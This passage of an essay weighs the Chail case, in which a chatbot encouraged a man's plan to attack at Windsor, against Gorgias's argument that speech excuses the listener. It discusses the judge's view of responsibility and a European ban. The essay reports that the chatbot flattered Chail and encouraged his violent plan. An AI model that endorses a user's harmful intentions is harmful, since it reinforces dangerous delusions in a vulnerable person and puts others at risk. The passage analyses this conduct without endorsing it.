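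The chatbot therefore helped Chail's case only as part of his illness. Hilliard considered how far Chail could exercise judgement, make rational choices and understand what he was doing, all of which are matters of degree. This method is better than Gorgias's, whose verdict on Helen leaves no room for degrees. A grievance, a rejection by the army, loneliness, psychosis and a flattering machine all contributed to what Chail did, and it would be strange if any one of them had to excuse him entirely or not at all.

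But the case is a weak test of Gorgias's claim about speech, because Chail already wanted to do what the chatbot encouraged. If a machine had given a contented man the plan and supported it with invented evidence, Hilliard's main reason for holding Chail responsible would not apply. Even if the European ban had been in force and applied in England, it would have been hard to use in Chail's case for a similar reason, since someone would have had to show that he would not have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

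The chatbot's words also helped to stop him. Chail told the police that while hiding in the castle grounds he remembered its answer that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that he gave up the plan because of it. By Gorgias's reasoning, Chail would deserve no credit for this, since speech had moved him again. But Chail told the police, "It was me that changed my mind." If so, he could weigh at least one of the chatbot's answers and decide for himself to act on it, which makes it harder to say that the encouraging answers compelled him.
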